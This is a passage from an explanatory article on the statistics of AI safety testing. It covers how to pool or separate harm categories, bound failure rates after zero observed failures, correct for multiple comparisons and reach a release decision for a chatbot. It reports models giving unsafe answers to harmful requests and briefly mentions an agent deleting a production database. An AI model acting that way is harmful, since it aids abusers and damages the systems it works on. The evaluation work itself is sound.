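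These breakdowns are weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. Each rate is based on about 126 runs, but those runs repeat just 14 prompts, the seven scenarios in two wordings each. The gap between Claude's 98% and 49% is probably too large to result from which scenarios the researchers happened to write, but smaller gaps could.

One breakdown in the study is a bad guide to safety because it automatically counts runs without tool calls as safe. When the instructions encouraged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools, its share of safe runs unexpectedly rose from 21% to 50%, mostly because it made no tool calls in 35% of runs, up from 7% with neutral instructions. Among runs with at least one tool call, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%. Claude's lead has a similar explanation. With neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, and among runs with tool calls, all six models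 were safe in just 11% to 24%.

Whether an agent calls a tool is part of its response, and declining to call one is often the safe choice. Counting only the runs with tool calls therefore excludes the cases in which the agent behaved best, and can't show that Claude is no safer than the others. Cartagena and Teixeira are right that the 80% measures what Claude did, not how well it tells forbidden actions from permitted ones, but what it did matters for a release decision. Subgroups are safest to compare when evaluators define them by the prompt, which is fixed before the model responds.

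### When the differences are noise

The main argument against looking at subgroups is that many apparent differences are noise. In *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots*, Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz (2026) point out that subgroup findings in clinical trials often fail to replicate, because the groups are small and researchers examine many of them. In their example, 19 patient characteristics in a simulated heart trial produce 1,408 subgroups. Some would show surprisingly good or bad results even if the drug worked equally well for everyone.

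They ask how surprising the observed differences would be if all the groups were really alike. Adapted to unsafe rates, their measure of how far category j is from the overall rate is

T_j = (p̂_j − p̂) / √(σ²(1/n_j − 1/N)),

where p̂_j is the category's observed rate, p̂ is the overall rate, n_j and N are the numbers of prompts, and σ² is the variance of a single answer. The 1/N is subtracted because the category's own prompts are part of the overall rate. The evaluator then shuffles the results among all the prompts many times and records the largest T in each shuffle. This shows how extreme the most extreme category would be by chance alone.

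In the developer's data, T is 3.9 for category 8 and 2.1 for category 7. At least one category does as badly as category 8 in only about 0.7% of shuffles, so chance is a poor explanation for that result, though it could easily explain category 7's. Bornkamp and colleagues advise treating such probabilities as a measure of surprise, not a verdict. They also note that subgroup analyses are generally more reliable when researchers plan them in advance and have enough data.

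This is a good way to avoid mistaking random differences for real ones, but it doesn't show that a category is safe. The shuffles test whether category 7 differs from the rest, while the developer needs to know whether its rate exceeds 12%. If every category had a true rate of 15%, none would stand out, but all would be over the limit.

Beam's results show how hard it can be to tell a real weakness from noise. Suppose each of the 15 categories had about 100 independent harmful requests, as the test's design roughly implies, and Beam's true failure rate was 11.1% in every category. The worst category would then typically show a failure rate of 16% to 17% by chance. The observed rate for biological weapons was 16.7%. A homogeneity test on all 15 categories, under the same assumption about the requests, gives a p-value of about 0.46. Beam's results alone are therefore weak evidence that it handles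 requests about biological weapons worse than those about other subjects.

The other models' results make chance a less convincing explanation. Reflection AI tested 13 models, including Beam, and biological weapons was the worst category for nine of them. If each model's worst category were random, it would be biological weapons for only about one model. But every model faced the same conversations, so the pattern may mean only that those conversations were unusually hard. Testing the models on new conversations about biological weapons would help show whether they handle the subject worse in general.

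## What zero observed failures say about each category

Suppose the developer retrains the chatbot, writes 50 new prompts for each of the eight harm categories, and gets 400 safe answers. Every category now has an observed failure rate of zero. The true rates may still differ, and the developer needs to know how high they could be.

### The highest rate that a clean test allows

If a category's true unsafe rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts all draw safe answers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

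(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is 5.8% for 50 prompts with no failures and 0.75% for 400. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, gives 6% for 50 prompts and 0.75% for 400.

Medical researchers have long used these limits. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula and uses it to plan small trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless.

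AI developers may also be tempted to treat zero observed failures as a failure rate of zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) warn in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They had a language model complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens, before and after training it to do so securely. Two thousand attempts typically produced no insecure answer from either version, and it took a few hundred thousand to show whether the training had helped. They also cite recent reports of zero failures, including a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 0.11%.

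The difference between zero and a small upper limit matters most when many people use a system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures by multiplying the estimated failure rate by the expected number of queries. If the estimate is zero, the predicted number of failures is zero however many queries there are. At the developer's upper limit of 0.75%, a million harmful requests would produce about 7,500 unsafe answers, if the requests had the same mix as the test.

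### Why the usual interval fails

An observed rate of zero makes the standard error zero, so the plus-or-minus interval has no width. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, fails in the same way because resampling 50 safe answers can only produce safe answers. Bowyer and colleagues show both problems on real tests with 15 and 20 questions.

Their simulated coverage of 92.5% for 100 questions understates the problem for rare failures. They drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so few of their simulated tests had zero failures. If a category's true unsafe rate is 2%, 50 prompts produce no unsafe answers 36% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate, so its overall coverage is only about 64%.

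The exact limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious in general. After 50 prompts without a failure, it gives a 95% upper limit of 5.8%. The two alternatives they recommend give 5.1% (Wilson) and 5.7% (a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand). The Bayesian limit equals the exact limit for 51 prompts without a failure, so the prior has the same effect as one extra safe answer.

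The exact limit is the best default for a clean safety test, because any lower limit breaks the 95% guarantee. For example, a category with a true rate just above Wilson's 5.1% would pass 50 prompts cleanly about 7% of the time. (Wilson's two-sided interval, used for the original data, doesn't have this problem here. Its upper end is 7.1%, the same as the exact method's.)

Bayesian limits also depend on the prior, and a test with no failures does little to reduce its influence. Another common prior, a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. It lowers the limit by about a third, to about 3.75%, even though statisticians describe both priors as uninformative.

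### The average is bounded, but the worst category is not

The 0.75% limit from all 400 prompts applies to the average rate even if the categories differ. Let the true rates be p₁ to p₈, with an average of p̄. The chance of a clean test is

(1 − p₁)^50 × (1 − p₂)^50 × … × (1 − p₈)^50 ≤ (1 − p̄)^400.

The inequality holds because, for a fixed average, the product is largest when all the rates are equal. Therefore, if the average exceeded 0.75%, the chance of observing no failures would be less than 5%, however the risk was divided across categories.

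For the worst category, suppose category 8 has an unsafe rate of p and the other seven never fail. The chance of a clean test is then

(1 − p)^50 × 1^350 = (1 − p)^50.

The 350 prompts from the other categories don't affect the upper limit on category 8's failure rate. That limit depends only on the 50 category 8 prompts, none of which produced a failure, so it is still 5.8%.

The two limits are consistent. An average of 0.75% over eight equal categories means their rates add up to 6%, and the data don't show how that 6% is divided, so all of it could be in one category. Adding more categories of the same size wouldn't lower the limit for each one. With k categories of n prompts each, the average is at most about 3/(kn), but one category's rate could be k times the average, which brings its limit back to 3/n.

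Pooling therefore lowers the upper limit on the average failure rate by a factor of eight but doesn't change the limit for the worst category. Drug-safety reviewers reason the same way. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the rule of three to age and gender subgroups, where each subgroup's limit depends on how many patients it contains.

### What assuming similarity adds

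If all eight categories had the same true rate, the 0.75% limit would apply to each. A hierarchical model assumes only that the rates vary by some amount around an average, and its conclusions depend heavily on that amount.

Suppose the true rates follow a beta distribution with an average of 0.5%. In one version of the model they have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and in the other, 1 point. Updating each version with the clean test gives:

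| | Standard deviation 0.1 points | Standard deviation 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate in each category | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| Chance that at least one category exceeds 2% | practically zero | 13% |
| Chance of 400 safe answers under this model | 14% | 25% |

The point estimates are misleading because the model with the greater risk of a bad category gives the lower estimate, since it shrinks less toward the average.

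The last row shows why the developer can't use the test to choose between the two models. A clean test has a 25% chance under the model in which the categories are less alike and a 14% chance under the other, which is only weak evidence for the first.

Other checks also cannot show whether the categories differ. The homogeneity test is undefined because it divides by the expected number of unsafe answers, which is zero. The earlier method of estimating the between-group variance gives zero, which implies complete pooling, but it gives zero whenever a test finds no unsafe answers. A category with a true unsafe-answer rate of 4% still has a 13% chance of producing none in 50 prompts.

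Any evidence that the categories have similar failure rates therefore has to come from something other than the zero observed failures. The old chatbot's observed rates ranged from 2% to 20%, which gives no reason to expect the new chatbot's true rates to be within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other.

An evaluator who can't defend a single value for the variation can report results for a range of values. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, do this with a model called HIP-LLM. It divides a language model's work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python tasks. Within a domain, the subdomains' success rates follow

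θ_j ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν),

where μ is the average and ν controls how closely the rates cluster around it. A large ν means strong pooling. (In the table above, ν is about 5,000 in the first version and 50 in the second.) An evaluator might expect an average success rate of 80% to 90%, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. HIP-LLM tries many priors within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest probabilities that result.

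Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied it to four language models on two coding tests and two reading tests. Changing the assumptions about pooling made the range of results wider or narrower but barely moved its centre. (Their ranking of the models is less reliable. The text puts Claude Haiku 3.5 last on one reading test, where their table gives it the highest accuracy.)

The centre shouldn't be expected to stay this stable after a safety test with no failures. The four models failed between 9% and 58% of the questions on each test, so the data largely determined the centre. In the developer's case, changing the amount of pooling halves the estimate. HIP-LLM's approach is still useful there, because it would make the developer report that the chance of a category's failure rate being above 2% is between practically zero and 13%. Even this range covers only priors with an average failure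 rate of 0.5%.

### How many clean prompts it takes

Without an assumption of similarity, each category needs enough prompts of its own. Solving the exact formula for n gives the middle column below:

| Upper limit on the unsafe rate | Clean prompts for one category | Clean prompts per category for eight joint limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 505 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,073 |

The last column gives 95% confidence that all eight limits are correct at once. The chance that at least one limit is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the developer allows each limit an error rate of 5%/8, or 0.625%. Lowering all eight limits to 1% takes 4,040 prompts in total, while lowering the limit on the average failure rate to 1% takes only about 300. With the original 50 prompts per category, each limit is 9.7%, compared with 5.8% when 95% confidence applies to each category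 separately.

The developer needs the stricter numbers if they will report a limit for any category that shows no failures. If all eight categories had true rates of 5.8%, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one showed no failures and looked safer than it was. The middle column is enough if the developer will make a claim only when all eight categories show no failures, because a category with a true rate above the limit would show a failure and prevent the claim at least 95% of the time.

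These are the minimum numbers of prompts, because they assume no failures. To show that a category's failure rate is below 1% despite one unsafe answer, the developer would need 473 prompts instead of 299.

### Repeated runs and unfamiliar prompts

Evaluators can easily collect many attempts by running the same prompts repeatedly, but the results may not apply to other prompts. The 2,000 attempts in the secret-token example all used one prompt. That suits Reichherzer and colleagues, who want to know how often a model fails on a given prompt, but it provides little evidence about other coding tasks.

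*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* collected 9,000 answers from each model using only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been safe and the repeated runs were independent, the rule of three would give a reasonable upper limit of 0.03% on the average failure rate for those 90 prompts. The limit for the wider set of similar prompts would be about 3.3%, a hundred times higher, because a sample of 90 can miss prompts that always cause failures. If 3% of all similar prompts made the model fail every time, the sample would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

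Repeated runs are still useful because a prompt that draws one safe answer may draw an unsafe one later. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that the chance of an unsafe answer to a given prompt may be as low as one in a million, which ten attempts would almost never reveal. After ten safe answers, the upper bound on that prompt's unsafe rate is still about 26%, and the paper adds that repeated answers aren't always independent.

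A clean result also depends on the grader. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the developer's grader misses 30% of unsafe answers, the upper limit on the true failure rate after 50 prompts with no observed failures rises from 5.8% to 8.3% (5.8%/0.7).

No formula extends these limits to prompts unlike those in the test. On C-SafeQA, one kind of disguise drew unsafe answers about 6% of the time and another 91%, so finding no failures with the first would have been almost no evidence about the second. The same problem arises if the developer trains the chatbot on the prompts it failed and then retests it on them. The chatbot may have learned to refuse only those prompts, so finding no failures on the retest would be weak evidence of how it responds to new ones.

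## Deciding what may be pooled before a deployment decision

With 50 prompts per category, the developer can't show that any two harm categories have similar rates. A decision to merge them therefore has to rest partly on what the categories are. So far they have had only numbers, so suppose they cover these requests:

| Category | Requests for help with | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | card fraud | 2 of 50 |
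| 2 | harassing a named person | 1 of 50 |
| 3 | making poisons | 3 of 50 |
| 4 | fake invoices | 2 of 50 |
| 5 | investment scams | 2 of 50 |
| 6 | hiding an eating disorder | 1 of 50 |
| 7 | breaking into online accounts | 7 of 50 |
| 8 | writing malware | 10 of 50 |

### Grounds that don't come from the results

Before reporting two categories as one, the developer should check that unsafe answers in both cause equally severe harm, that the harm comes about in the same way, and that the same safeguard should prevent it. The developer should also check that the same kinds of users send both types of request, and that it would take the same action if either category's rate of unsafe answers were too high.

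The three fraud categories match on all five points. An unsafe answer in any of them costs victims money by giving a swindler convincing text. The only safeguard is the chatbot's training to refuse, and the same people send all three kinds of request. The remedy for a high rate of unsafe answers is also the same, which is to add more fraud examples to the training.

If the developer would treat a failure the same way whichever kind of fraud it involved, they can base the decision on the overall rate for fraud, even if the three true rates differ. This works only if the test has the three kinds in realistic proportions.

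Statistical similarity can't replace these grounds. Beam's 15 harm categories together passed a homogeneity test (p = 0.46), so a developer relying on that test would merge biological weapons with adult sexual content. Categories 2 and 6 have identical counts in the invented data, but category 2 involves harm to someone else, while category 6 involves harm to the user, who may be a teenager. A high rate in category 6 might call for answers that guide users toward medical help, which would not help against the harassment in category 2.

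Categories 7 and 8 are harder to decide on because both concern computer crime and their rates don't differ significantly (p = 0.60). Suppose a separate code scanner screens malware requests, while only refusal training guards against requests for help with account break-ins. The developer couldn't tell from the merged rate of 17% whether to repair the scanner or retrain the chatbot. The rates may also diverge later, since an update to the scanner would change only one of them. In the biology trial, the results for the five tasks were also statistically compatible, although the language models gave usable instructions for cell culture and often wrong ones for cloning.

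Two categories with the same failure rate and safeguard can still need different remedies. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on AI evaluation, contrasts an agent that always fails the same tasks with one that fails different tasks on each run. Both might fail 30% of the time, but a developer can identify the tasks that always fail and fix or block them. Evaluators need repeated runs to tell the two patterns apart.

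People with relevant expertise should judge severity. Scale AI, a data company, tested about 30 models on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models' judgments of the questions' severity differed significantly from those of experts. A developer who let a language model sort prompts by severity could pool very different harms.

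Differences between categories matter for pooling only if they would change the deployment decision. Any two categories differ in some way, so if every difference counted, evaluators could never pool any. Card fraud and fake invoices, for example, differ in many ways that would not affect the decision.

### Deriving a margin from the harm

Even if the developer considers the fraud categories interchangeable, differences in how much the chatbot helps with each still matter, because a swindler may also consider them interchangeable and switch to whichever kind the chatbot helps with most. The developer can set the equivalence margin, the largest difference it will treat as negligible, according to the harm that missing a difference of that size would do.

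Suppose the developer merges two categories of equal size whose true rates differ by δ. The riskier one's rate is δ/2 above the merged rate. If N harmful requests a year fall in that category, the merged figure leaves out Nδ/2 unsafe answers. Let A be the largest number of extra unsafe answers a year that wouldn't change what the developer does. The margin is then

m = 2A/N.

With 20,000 card-fraud requests a year and an A of 200, the margin is 2 percentage points. If an unsafe answer about poisons does ten times as much harm, A falls to 20, and the margin for the same number of requests falls to 0.2 points. At rates near 7%, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 2,790 prompts in each category, and showing it within 0.2 points would take about 279,000. An equivalence test is rarely a practical way to justify merging categories for the most severe harms. Switching makes the margin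 even smaller because it raises N for the weakest category.

The release limit gives another margin. Among k equally large categories whose true rates all lie within m of one another, the riskiest can exceed the average by at most (k − 1)m/k. If L is the release limit and U is an upper limit on the merged rate, every category is within L as long as

m ≤ k(L − U)/(k − 1).

The fraud categories had 6 unsafe answers in 150, for which the exact one-sided 95% upper limit is 7.7%. With k = 3 and a 12% release limit, m can be as large as 6.4 points. The developer can therefore say that each kind of fraud is within the release limit only if they assume that no two kinds differ by more than 6.4 points. There isn't enough data to tell whether that assumption is true, because a 90% interval for the gap between any two kinds, built from their Wilson limits, is ±7.9 points.

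Merging the two categories requires assuming that they differ by no more than 6.4 points. That figure would be a poor margin for an equivalence test on the same data because it depends on U, which comes from the results. The 2-point margin is stricter because it also counts extra harm that would leave both categories under the release limit.

### When every category must be shown safe

One way to apply the developer's release rule is to test each category separately and require every one to have a rate significantly below 12% at the 5% level.

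Requiring every category to pass its own test, which statisticians call an intersection–union test, needs no correction for the number of tests. If some category's true rate is 12% or more, that category passes at most 5% of the time, so the chatbot is released at most 5% of the time. This limit applies to releasing all the categories together, so it would no longer hold if the developer enabled only the ones that passed.

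Requiring each category to pass separately results in low power. With 50 prompts, a category passes only if it has at most one unsafe answer. A chatbot with a true unsafe-answer rate of 4% in every category would pass any one category with probability 0.40, and all eight with probability 0.40⁸, or about 0.0007. To give that chatbot an 81% chance of passing all eight, the developer would need 140 prompts per category, with up to ten unsafe answers allowed in each.

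Merging the three fraud categories helps only with fraud. If their true rates were 4%, the chance that all three pass would be 6% when tested separately, whereas the merged group of 150 prompts would have a 98% chance of passing. The chance that the other five categories all pass would still be only about 1%.

In the developer's results, categories 2 and 6 pass. Categories 1, 4 and 5 each narrowly fail, with p-values of 0.051, but pass when pooled, with a p-value of 0.0006. Because pooling changes the result, the developer has to justify it before seeing the counts.

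### When any category may raise an alarm

The opposite rule is to release the chatbot unless some category shows an unsafe-answer rate significantly above 12%. At the 5% level, a category of 50 prompts needs 11 unsafe answers to meet that standard, and category 8 had ten (p = 0.07). No category has been shown unsafe, so this rule allows release, while the earlier rule blocks it on the same results because six categories haven't been shown safe.

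Here the number of tests does matter. If all eight true rates were exactly 12%, eight independent tests at 5% would raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. (With 50 prompts the figure is about 23%, because counts are whole numbers and 11 unsafe answers is a slightly stricter threshold than 5%. If the true rates are well below 12%, false alarms are much rarer.)

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with eight categories, each needs a p-value of 0.00625 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/8, the next with 5%/7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

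False-discovery control aims at something else, which is to keep the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below 5%. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, puts the p-values in order and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 5%/8. That category and all those with smaller p-values raise an alarm. Suppose a larger test gave p-values of 0.004, 0.007 and 0.018 for three categories and above 0.2 for the rest:

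| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.00625, alarm | 0.00625, alarm | 0.00625, alarm |
| 0.007 | 0.00625, no alarm | 0.00714, alarm | 0.01250, alarm |
| 0.018 | 0.00625, no alarm | 0.00833, no alarm | 0.01875, alarm |

All three methods reduce false alarms, but they also miss more real problems. With 50 prompts, the Bonferroni correction raises the alarm threshold from 11 unsafe answers to 13. A category with a true unsafe-answer rate of 20% would then trigger the alarm in 19% of tests, down from 42%.

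Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that a category is over the limit. Raising an alarm has the lower expected cost when

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever q exceeds 5%. The earlier rule that no category may have more than a 5% chance of exceeding 12% suits a developer who weighs the two errors this way.

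An alarm takes little work to follow up if it only means writing more prompts. The developer could then flag any category whose observed rate is above 12%, which takes seven unsafe answers in 50. This threshold would catch a category with a true rate of 20% about 90% of the time. If all eight true rates were 4%, it would flag at least one category in only about 3% of tests. Corrections for multiple comparisons make more sense when each alarm takes a lot of work to follow up, or when an audit covers hundreds of subgroups and the team has time to investigate only a few.

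### Vulnerable subgroups and detectable ones

A small p-value doesn't mean that a problem is serious, and a large one doesn't mean that it is minor. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* keeps the two apart. It compares two models that predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, a random forest and a logistic regression, and asks where the choice between them matters most. For each subgroup it computes

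V = 0.25D + 0.25M + 0.5DM,

where D is the gap between the two models' accuracy divided by 0.30, and M is a severity score, 1 − e^(−3π), based on the subgroup's death rate π. (The accuracy measure is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.) A subgroup becomes high priority only if V is significantly above 0.25 and the gap is significantly above 0.05.

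Many of the 158 subgroups overlap, since a patient can count as both elderly and cardiac, so their results are correlated. The study therefore uses the Romano–Wolf procedure, which works through the subgroups in steps, as Holm's method does, but sets its thresholds by resampling the patients 2,000 times to estimate that correlation. An AI evaluation has the same structure when one prompt counts toward both "fraud" and "Welsh".

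Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest V, 0.307, but the subgroup was too small for adequate power and didn't meet the full rule. Cardiac patients of all ages were the only subgroup with both adequate power and a statistically distinguishable gap. Their V was 0.193, with a 95% interval of 0.163 to 0.223, entirely below the 0.25 threshold. An auditor who looked only at well-established findings would overlook the older cardiac patients, but ranking subgroups by V alone would overstate the evidence about them.

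The index is less objective than it looks. The study derives its weights by optimisation, but the best value for the first two was zero, and they came out at 0.25 only because the study allowed nothing lower. The logistic regression was also clearly the weaker model overall, which may explain some of the disagreement. The separation of severity from detectability doesn't depend on these details.

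For a release decision, a vulnerable but underpowered subgroup should get priority for more data. Category 3 is the clearest example in the developer's test. If its limit is set at 1.2% because an unsafe answer about poisons can do greater harm, the developer needs at least 249 prompts without a failure.

### Spending prompts where the decision is closest

The most direct alternative to pooling is to test more items, which needn't be divided equally among the categories. Suppose the developer can add 400 prompts. An equal split gives category 8 another 50, and if its true rate is 20%, a test on those 50 has a 42% chance of showing that the rate is over 12%. If the developer divides the 400 between categories 7 and 8 instead, the chance rises to about 90%. The final tests should use only the new prompts, because the old results determined which categories got them.

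The closer a category's true rate is to 12%, the more prompts the developer needs to tell which side it falls on. To have an 80% chance of showing that a category is over 12%, the developer needs about 120 prompts if its true rate is 20%, and about 1,700 if it is 14%. When a test would take that many prompts, it makes more sense to improve the chatbot than to keep measuring.

A developer who wants to know whether a new version is better can gain precision without merging subgroups by testing both versions on the same prompts. Suppose the old version gives unsafe answers to ten of the 50 malware prompts, and the new one gives unsafe answers to four of those ten and to no others. If the results are treated as separate samples, 10 in 50 and 4 in 50 don't differ significantly (p = 0.15). A paired test uses the six prompts on which the versions disagree, and the new version is safer on all six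 (p = 0.03). This shows improvement, but it doesn't show that the new version is within the limit.

With a stopping rule, evaluators use the results so far to decide when a category has had enough prompts. Ordinary significance tests aren't designed for this. If evaluators run a two-sided 5% test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

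*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when estimates are precise enough. It tracks a Bayesian 97% credible interval for each item and each group of items. By default, it stops sampling once the interval is narrower than a chosen width or once more data barely narrow it. At the group level, a hierarchical model shares information between items.

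In the main experiment, Pilditch used a width of 5 percentage points in nine settings, with about 200 items and ten attempts at each. He ran all of the roughly 2,000 planned attempts and recorded where the software would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of them, 81% on average. For yes-or-no scores, the kind in the developer's test, it would have skipped 59% to 84%. The shortened runs' scores differed from the full runs' by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

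Those savings come from tests with many repeated attempts, but the developer asks each prompt only once. A 97% interval 5 percentage points wide requires roughly 290 independent prompts if the rate is 4% and 1,200 if it is 20%. With 50 prompts per category, under the rule, the developer would have to keep testing every category. Category 8 would take the most prompts, to measure precisely a rate that may be well above the limit.

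A rule based on the decision would stop testing a category once the chance that its rate is over 12% falls below 5% or rises above 95%. If all rates are considered equally likely beforehand, testing would stop at 50 prompts for every category except 3 and 7. Category 8 would stop with a 96% chance of being over the limit, but under the beta-binomial model that chance was only 83%, so its testing would continue. The developer has to choose the prior before the test, and should simulate the whole rule to estimate how often it would lead to the release of a chatbot that is over the limit.

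Rare failures need special care, because an interval narrows quickly during a run of safe answers. When the measured rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. The main experiment never triggered this adjustment, since its lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch reports a separate test of it. Pilditch designed the adjustment to catch rare successes at a dangerous task, so it applies only to low scores. In a safety test, evaluators should therefore score an unsafe answer as 1. If they score safe answers as 1 instead, a chatbot that is safe 99.5% of the time gets a high score, and optstop does not widen its interval.

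Pilditch also warns that coarse groups may hide differences, although they reach the required precision faster, and recommends separate groups for every factor that may affect performance. A developer who merged categories to stop testing sooner would use fewer prompts but lose the information the test was meant to provide.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

Official guidance covers part of this. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft of AI 800-2, with comments open until 31 March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. In July, *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), still cited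 that draft. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a separate draft, SP 2400-801, about measuring how much AI helps people.

Under guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should define precisely, before the test, what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. But the guidance excludes refusal tests like the developer's, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results, the stage at which most pooling decisions arise.

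For a release decision, the plan should list the categories the developer will merge and justify each merger. It should also set a limit for each harm, any equivalence margins, the decision rule, the priors, and the rule for stopping or adding prompts. Numbers chosen in advance still need to be justified. The clinical framework fixed its thresholds beforehand but left the justification for four of them to be documented in its analysis plan. The plan should also specify what happens after an inconclusive result. Otherwise, a developer under pressure can treat "not shown unsafe" as a pass.

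Princeton University researchers argue that the draft should recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures as well as averages, because an accuracy score counts a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted production database as one failure each. The draft already mentions worst-case behaviour as a possible objective for high-stakes assessments, and suggests that evaluators consider reporting item-level results as well as totals.

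Their advice applies to the developer's case, so the report should give the count and interval for every category, including merged ones, so that readers can undo a merger they disagree with. It should also state how many independent scenarios the prompts came from, which assumptions about gaps between categories the merged figures depend on, how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors, and which analyses the developer thought of only after seeing the data.

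### The verdict on the eight categories

Suppose the developer had written such a plan, with fraud as one group, everything else separate, a 1.2% limit for poisons and a 12% limit for the rest, and release only if every group passes. The results would be:

| Group | Unsafe answers | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (1, 4 and 5) | 6 of 150 | 12% | Passes |
| Harassment (2) | 1 of 50 | 12% | Passes |
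| Eating disorders (6) | 1 of 50 | 12% | Passes |
| Poisons (3) | 3 of 50 | 1.2% | Fails, and is probably over the limit |
| Account break-ins (7) | 7 of 50 | 12% | Fails, needs more data or retraining |
| Malware (8) | 10 of 50 | 12% | Fails, needs repair |

The developer should not release the chatbot. Three unsafe answers in 50 on poisons looked unremarkable under the common limit, but a true rate of 1.2% would produce three or more only about 2% of the time. The malware rate hasn't been proved to be over 12%, but this rule requires the developer to prove that it isn't, and repairing the scanner is a better use of money than measuring the fault more exactly. The rate for account break-ins is the most uncertain. If the true rate is 8%, testing about 365 new prompts would give an 80% chance of showing that it is under 12%. If it is 14%, more testing won't make it pass.

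Any retraining changes the chatbot, so the passes for fraud, harassment and eating disorders would no longer count. The developer would have to test every group again on new prompts. A reasonable plan would use 150 prompts for fraud, 249 for poisons and 140 for each of the other four groups, or 959 in total. If the new version's true rate of unsafe answers were 0.1% for poisons and 4% for everything else, it would pass all six tests about 69% of the time. Most of the risk of failing comes from poisons, where a single unsafe answer in 249 would fail the test.
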